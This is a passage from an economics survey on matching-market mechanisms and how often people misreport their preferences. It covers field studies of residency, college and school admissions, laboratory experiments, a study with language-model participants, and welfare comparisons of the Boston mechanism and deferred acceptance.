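No mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee a smaller loss. In the example that proves this, each agent values each item at 1 with probability 1/n² and at 0 otherwise. The market has one valuable pairing on average, and rankings do not show which agent is in it.

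The √n argument fails here at the step that gives a devoted agent only a 1/10 chance. That step needs 100 agents to crowd onto ten favourites, whereas random favourites would cover about 63 items. Real demand lies somewhere in between. The exact construction is contrived, but crowding does occur in practice. In the Boston round described earlier, first choices were concentrated on far fewer schools than random choices would have been.

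Christodoulou and colleagues suggest two assumptions that might give better guarantees. One is that preferences have additional structure, of which the common values in the hiring market are an extreme case. The other is truth bias, or partial honesty, under which agents lie only if they gain by it. Minimal dishonesty is a stronger version of truth bias.

Random priority loses a factor of order √n even when agents report honestly, so truth bias cannot remove that loss. Truth bias could help a mechanism that asks for numerical values, because the devoted agents in the √n construction submit the same reports as nearly indifferent agents. Suppose the mechanism gives a group's item to the member who claims to want nothing else, if only one member claims this. Otherwise, the mechanism gives the item to a random member who did not make that claim.

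Without truth bias, a nearly indifferent agent can make the false claim and keep the item, since the devoted agent gets nothing whether or not she claims it too. With truth bias, the devoted agent makes her honest claim anyway. The liar then gets nothing whether or not she lies, so she reports honestly and the devoted agent gets the item. This rule works for one artificial market and is not a general solution.

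Results from voting also suggest caution. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* proves that with n truth-biased voters and a fixed tie-breaking order, the price of anarchy is still 2n/3.

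## What misreporting costs in laboratories and real markets

The price of anarchy and the price of stability compare equilibrium matchings with the best possible matching. Studies of real markets and laboratory games instead record what people actually submitted, which need not be an equilibrium, and usually compare the result with truthful reporting or another mechanism rather than with the optimum. Most of their figures are therefore closer to a comparison with truthful reporting than to either price.

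### Misreporting where honesty is best

Honest lists should be at least as common in the American residency match as anywhere else, because applicants are highly educated, care a lot about the result and get plenty of advice. Since 1998 the clearing house has used a version of student-proposing deferred acceptance (DA). Some adjustments keep it from being exactly strategy-proof, but in simulations using five years of data, Roth and Elliott Peranson found at most nine applicants a year, out of 20,000 to 25,000, who could have gained by misreporting.

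*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a 2012 survey of 579 students from 23 medical schools, taken after they had submitted their lists but before they knew their matches. Of these students, 17% said their list did not give their true order of preference. 5% said they had chosen their list strategically, two students thought they had made a mistake, and the other 11% gave different reasons, often family or location. Some of that 11% may have submitted truthful lists, since a student who wants to live near her partner does prefer the nearby hospital. The 5% is therefore a safer estimate than the 17% of how many misunderstood the mechanism. Strategic misreporting was more common among men, students with weaker academic records and applicants to competitive specialties.

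*“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, detects misreports from the rankings applicants submit, so it doesn't rely on what people admit in a survey. It studies the Israeli match for graduate psychology programmes, which adopted a form of DA in 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with and without funding, and applicants rank the two separately. The funding is prestigious and has no conditions, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher, or lists only that one, is almost certainly misreporting.

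Of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 in which such a misreport could be detected, 137 (19.5%) contained one. About half of these left out the funded place and about half ranked it below the unfunded one. Applicants may also have misreported in undetectable ways, such as leaving out their favourite programme. Hassidim and colleagues compared survey answers with the lists and found that the survey underestimated misreporting, so the 5% among American medical students may also be too low.

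Weak applicants misreported more. Those whom no programme found acceptable were twice as likely as others to rank an unfunded place over a funded one. To test whether poor prospects cause misreporting, Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Shengwu Li in which subjects chose prizes in order of priority, after receiving a signal that gave them a good idea of their own priority. Nearly 30% of the lists were dishonest, and a signal of low priority made a dishonest list much more likely.

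Fear of disappointment could explain this pattern. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, assume that students compare their result with what they expected, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Suppose a student is sure of her district school and has a chance p of getting into a popular school worth d more to her. Listing the popular school first raises her expected value by pd, but in their model loss aversion subtracts Λp(1 − p)d, where Λ measures the extra weight she gives to losses. She is better off leaving the popular school off her list when p is below 1 − 1/Λ, which is 20% if Λ = 1.25.

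A student like this already understands the mechanism, so explaining it to her again would not help. Under minimal dishonesty, nobody lies unless it gets them a better partner, which rules out her list and all the other misreports described so far.

### Which mistakes change the assignment

A misreport under DA does not harm the applicant if an honest list would have got her the same place. Artemov, Che and He (2022), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, compare three field studies on this point: the Israeli one, Ran Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó's study of Hungarian college admissions, and their own earlier study of Australian college admissions. All three look for applicants who pass up a scholarship or funding at a programme they apply to anyway. The Israeli figures below come from a later version of that study, so they differ slightly from those above.

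| | Could reveal a mistake | Made one | Lost a better place by it | Losers as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 to 1,479 | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Australia | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 to 201 | 0.5% to 6.9% |
| Israel | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 to 10 | 0.4% to 1.5% |

The fourth column gives ranges because the figures depend on applicants' true preferences, which the researchers cannot see. Even at the top of the ranges, at least 80% of the mistakes made no difference to the applicant who made them. Shorrer and Sóvágó also found that mistakes were more common where the expected loss was smaller; an applicant with no chance of a scholarship, for example, loses nothing by leaving it off her list.

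The few mistakes that matter can be expensive. A 2017 draft of the Hungarian study, cited by Meisner and von Wangenheim, put the average loss from a costly mistake at $3,000 to $3,500. It classed 12% to 19% of mistakes as costly and estimated an average loss of $347 to $738 across all mistakes, including harmless ones. A later estimate of the costly share is only 4% to 9%. If the loss from each costly mistake stayed the same, the average loss across all mistakes would drop to roughly $130 to $330.

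These counts come from correcting one applicant's list at a time and checking whether her own place changes, so they leave out how her mistake affects everyone else. An example from Artemov and colleagues, with three students and one seat per college, shows why that effect matters.

| Student | True order | College | Priority order of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 3, 1 |
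| 3 | A, B, C | C | any |

Suppose student 3 lists only college C, and the others are honest. Students 1 and 2 get their first choices. If student 3 were honest too, she would displace student 2 at A, student 2 would displace student 1 at B, and student 1 would displace her at A. College B would then reject her, and she would end up at C anyway. Her mistake is harmless by the test used in the table.

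But it moves both of the other students from their second choice to their first. It also leaves two blocking pairs, because student 3 prefers A and B to C and has higher priority at each than the student admitted there. The stability ratio is 9/7, about 1.29. This is the same kind of fruitless application that supports unstable equilibria when lists are short.

### Why a market full of mistakes can still be nearly stable

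Artemov and colleagues prove that in large markets such chains usually stop mattering. They describe admissions by cutoffs. A college's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admits, and a college is within an applicant's reach if her score there meets the cutoff. A matching is stable if every applicant gets her favourite college among those within reach.

In the three-student market, student 3's score seems high enough for colleges A and B, but their cutoffs rise above it as soon as she applies. In a large market, one application should barely move a cutoff. The theorem keeps the number of colleges fixed and lets the numbers of applicants and seats grow. It concerns what Artemov and colleagues call a robust equilibrium, in which, for any small amount ε, everyone comes within ε of the best payoff available to them once the market is large enough. Applicants can still misreport their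 preferences if doing so lowers their payoff only very slightly.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that every combination of preferences and scores can occur, and that applicants of every kind report honestly with at least some small probability. A single changed list is then unlikely to set off a huge chain of rejections, so it hardly affects the cutoffs.
2. As the market grows, the cutoffs become predictable, and applicants can tell which colleges are within reach.
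3. Leaving out or misplacing a college that is out of reach costs almost nothing. Nearly every applicant may therefore submit a dishonest list.
4. Missing one's favourite college within reach has a real cost, so the share of applicants who do so must shrink to zero. Almost everyone gets that college, and the outcome approaches the stable matching that honest lists would produce.

In this limit, the stability ratio and the truthful comparison both tend to 1, even if almost no one reports truthfully. But a large market alone is not enough. Artemov and colleagues describe a growing market that violates their conditions, where one applicant can still shift the cutoffs.

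Swedish data support the idea that outcomes can be stable even when applicants don't rank schools honestly. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, report that Tommy Andersson and colleagues tested the assumption of honest reporting against that of stability in 75 datasets from 15 school districts. The test rejected honest reporting in favour of stability in 66 of the datasets. The test depends on having the right statistical model of preferences, so a rejection doesn't prove that applicants misreported.

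The second step of the argument looks weakest in practice, because applicants may badly misjudge where they can get in. Che and colleagues describe survey evidence from Chile, where school applicants under a strategy-proof system overestimate their chances, especially when those chances are low. As a result, they stop looking for schools too early and submit lists that are too short. An applicant who wrongly feels safe can end up without a place, and a robust equilibrium excludes mistakes this harmful.

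### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters assign the payoffs, so they know every subject's true preferences and can detect any misreport. In an early experiment, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez compared the Boston mechanism, DA and top trading cycles. Hassidim and colleagues report that about 30% of its subjects misreported under DA and more under top trading cycles, although both mechanisms are strategy-proof. Misreporting was much more common under Boston, which had the lowest efficiency in the main design. DA had the highest, even though top trading cycles would in theory be more efficient if everyone reported truthfully.

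Across experiments, between 30% and 70% of subjects report their preferences honestly under DA, according to a review cited in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026). These rates are hard to compare with the field figures because field researchers can detect only some kinds of misreport.

Caterina Calsamiglia, Guillaume Haeringer and Flip Klijn found that more subjects misreported when they could not list every school, mostly to make room for a safe one. Misreporting can be sensible when lists are capped, unlike under unrestricted DA, where it is pointless. Che and colleagues conclude that caps can cause significant welfare losses in real markets because more students go unassigned and others get worse matches. They describe a reform in Albania that brought private colleges into the central admissions system. It helped poorer students relative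 to richer ones but lowered overall welfare, because short lists and uncertain admission led applicants to choose too cautiously.

Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, replaced the preference list with a series of choices. A subject picks an item from a menu, and if she later loses it, she picks again from a smaller menu. They compared this with ordinary lists and with "obviously strategy-proof" versions, in which the worst result of playing correctly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. They used two allocation rules, top trading cycles and serial dictatorship, in which people choose in a fixed order.

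The obviously strategy-proof versions produced the most honest play wherever they could be used. Picking from menus produced more honest play than submitting lists under top trading cycles, but not under serial dictatorship. Under both rules, picking was significantly more efficient than submitting lists and about as efficient as the obviously strategy-proof versions. Deviations were rarer in the obviously strategy-proof versions, but more likely to lower subjects' payoffs. Ranking the mechanisms by how often subjects played honestly would therefore have given the wrong ranking by welfare.

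Subjects also sometimes missed "obvious" strategies. Under top trading cycles, 93% played correctly when they just had to take their favourite item, but only 56% did when they had to pass and wait for something better.

Hoshino and colleagues describe experiments with the Boston mechanism in which many subjects misreported their preferences but, even after repeated practice, failed to find the misreport that would have served them best. Such play can produce outcomes worse than the worst equilibrium, so no bound on the price of anarchy applies to it directly.

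### Language models as participants

Hoshino and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models in place of people. Each market had five proposers and five receivers, and all of them knew everyone's preferences. Two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the proposers' lists. The experiment covered five mechanisms, five sets of preferences and three cover stories (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with 100 trials of each combination.

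In the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison, 95% of the models' lists under DA were honest, against about 55% of human subjects' lists. People had been more honest, at about 70%, under efficiency-adjusted DA, a variant that removes fruitless applications that displace others. That variant is not strategy-proof, and the models' honesty rate was lower under it than under DA, at 87%. Under random priority their rate was 99% to 100%. Under Boston the models often misreported, and those that did usually got a partner at least as high in their true preferences as the one honest lists would have given them.

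Deferred acceptance (DA) produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the models negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, the share never exceeded 60%. If each proposer misreported independently 5% of the time, all five would be honest in only about 77% of trials, so some of the misreports under DA probably did not prevent a stable matching.

Strategy-proof mechanisms did not always lead to honest reports. Under top trading cycles, Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted variant. Efficiency and honesty were also lower when the prompt described a job market instead of schools or nurseries, although the underlying game was the same.

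### Boston against deferred acceptance in real districts

A district that uses the Boston mechanism has families' submitted lists but not their true preferences, so researchers must estimate those preferences before they can simulate a switch to DA. They calculate the admission chances that each possible list would have given a family, and treat the list it submitted as its choice among those lotteries. They then look for a distribution of the values families place on schools that explains these choices, and use it in the simulation. They often measure welfare in distance, so a better school is worth the number of extra miles a family would travel for it.

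In most estimates of this kind, average welfare is higher under the Boston mechanism, as Che and colleagues report. The main exceptions come from researchers who asked families what they believed.

| City and researchers | How the study treats families' beliefs | Higher average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts (Agarwal and Somaini) | Correct, or based on past results; also a mix of naive and strategic families | Boston |
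| Barcelona (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell) | A mix of naive and strategic families | Boston |
| Beijing (He) | Families avoid dominated lists | Boston |
| New Haven (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman) | Assumed correct | Boston |
| New Haven, same study | Measured by survey | DA |
| Amsterdam (De Haan and colleagues) | Assumed correct | Boston |
| Amsterdam, same study | Measured by survey, with mistakes in using them | DA |

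In New Haven, families' estimates of their admission chances were off by an average of 37 percentage points. Many did not realise that ranking a school lower reduces the chance of getting in. Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman estimate that welfare was 24% lower than in an equilibrium with fully informed families.

Beliefs can reverse the result in the earlier lottery example with three one-seat schools. Students 1 and 2 value schools A, B and C at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while student 3 values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With correct beliefs, student 3 ranks B first under Boston, and expected welfare is 1.2, compared with 1 under DA.

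Now suppose student 3 makes the New Haven mistake. She thinks B will still be available if she misses A, so she ranks A first. Students 1 and 2 each think they have no chance at A and rank B first. Student 3 gets A, one of the others gets B, and welfare is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The assignment still depends on the rankings families submit, but those rankings now reflect errors about their chances rather than how much they want each school.

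A researcher who assumed that the students' beliefs were correct would also misread these lists. Given what the others submitted, student 1 had an even chance of getting whichever of A or B he ranked first. Since he ranked B first, the researcher would infer that he prefers B. The misallocation would then look like two students competing for their favourite school while a third got hers.

Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini proved that any submitted list is optimal for some set of values, provided every school on it has a positive chance of admitting the student. Lists alone therefore cannot separate unusual tastes from poor strategy, however many are collected. Given the size of the errors in New Haven, the estimates that use surveys seem more credible for districts where families are poorly informed. They do not show that the Boston mechanism did worse in Cambridge, Barcelona or Beijing, where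 families may have judged their chances better.

Averages also don't show who gains. In Barcelona, only 4% of schools are private, but 14% of the families who took a risky approach and missed their preferred public school went private. Families with that option risk less by applying to a popular school. In parts of England, though, richer families avoided popular schools under the Boston mechanism even where they could have got in, which left room for poorer children. Camille Terrier and colleagues found that when England banned the mechanism, poorer children ended up in worse schools.

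Preferences estimated from DA lists can be wrong because applicants may leave off a school they want very much if it is out of reach. A reform could bring that school within reach. In simulations of such a reform, Artemov and colleagues found that assuming everyone would submit the same list again gave the wrong assignment for 40% of applicants. Estimating preferences on the assumption that people honestly rank their favourites reduced the error to 25%, and assuming only that the original matching was stable reduced it to 4.5%.

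### Measured against the optimum

None of the comparisons between Boston and DA measures the price of anarchy or the price of stability, because both mechanisms may be far from the best matching and the simulations do not search for a district's best and worst equilibria. The 24% loss in New Haven is not a measure of either one, because it is the gap between actual behaviour and an equilibrium, whereas both prices compare an equilibrium with the optimum.

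A 2017 study of New York by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, summarised by Che and colleagues, does compare welfare with an optimum. Before the city introduced deferred acceptance (DA), students could apply to five of more than 600 high-school programmes. Some received several offers while others received none, and officials placed most of those still unassigned near their homes. The study used neighbourhood assignment as the baseline and the assignment with the highest total welfare as the optimum. DA achieved about 80% of the possible gain over the baseline, and the old system at most 35%. Most of the improvement came from coordinating offers, rather than from making it safer for students to report their true preferences.

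Converting the 80% into a ratio of optimal to achieved welfare requires a value for neighbourhood assignment. The data don't supply one, because welfare measured in miles shows how much better one school is than another but has no natural zero. If neighbourhood assignment is worth nothing, the ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. If it is worth half as much as the optimum, DA reaches 90% of the optimum and the ratio is 1.11. If it is worth 90% as much, the ratio is 1.02. The same data can therefore support almost any ratio between 1 and 1.25.

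DA can fall short of the optimum even when everyone is honest, so the remaining 20% doesn't measure misreporting either. The optimum may also change as families' preferences change. Yusuke Narita studied New York families who were unhappy with their match and applied again, and over 70% of them reversed their original rankings. Most had changed their minds after learning more about the schools, so even honest first lists would have given a planner the wrong optimum.
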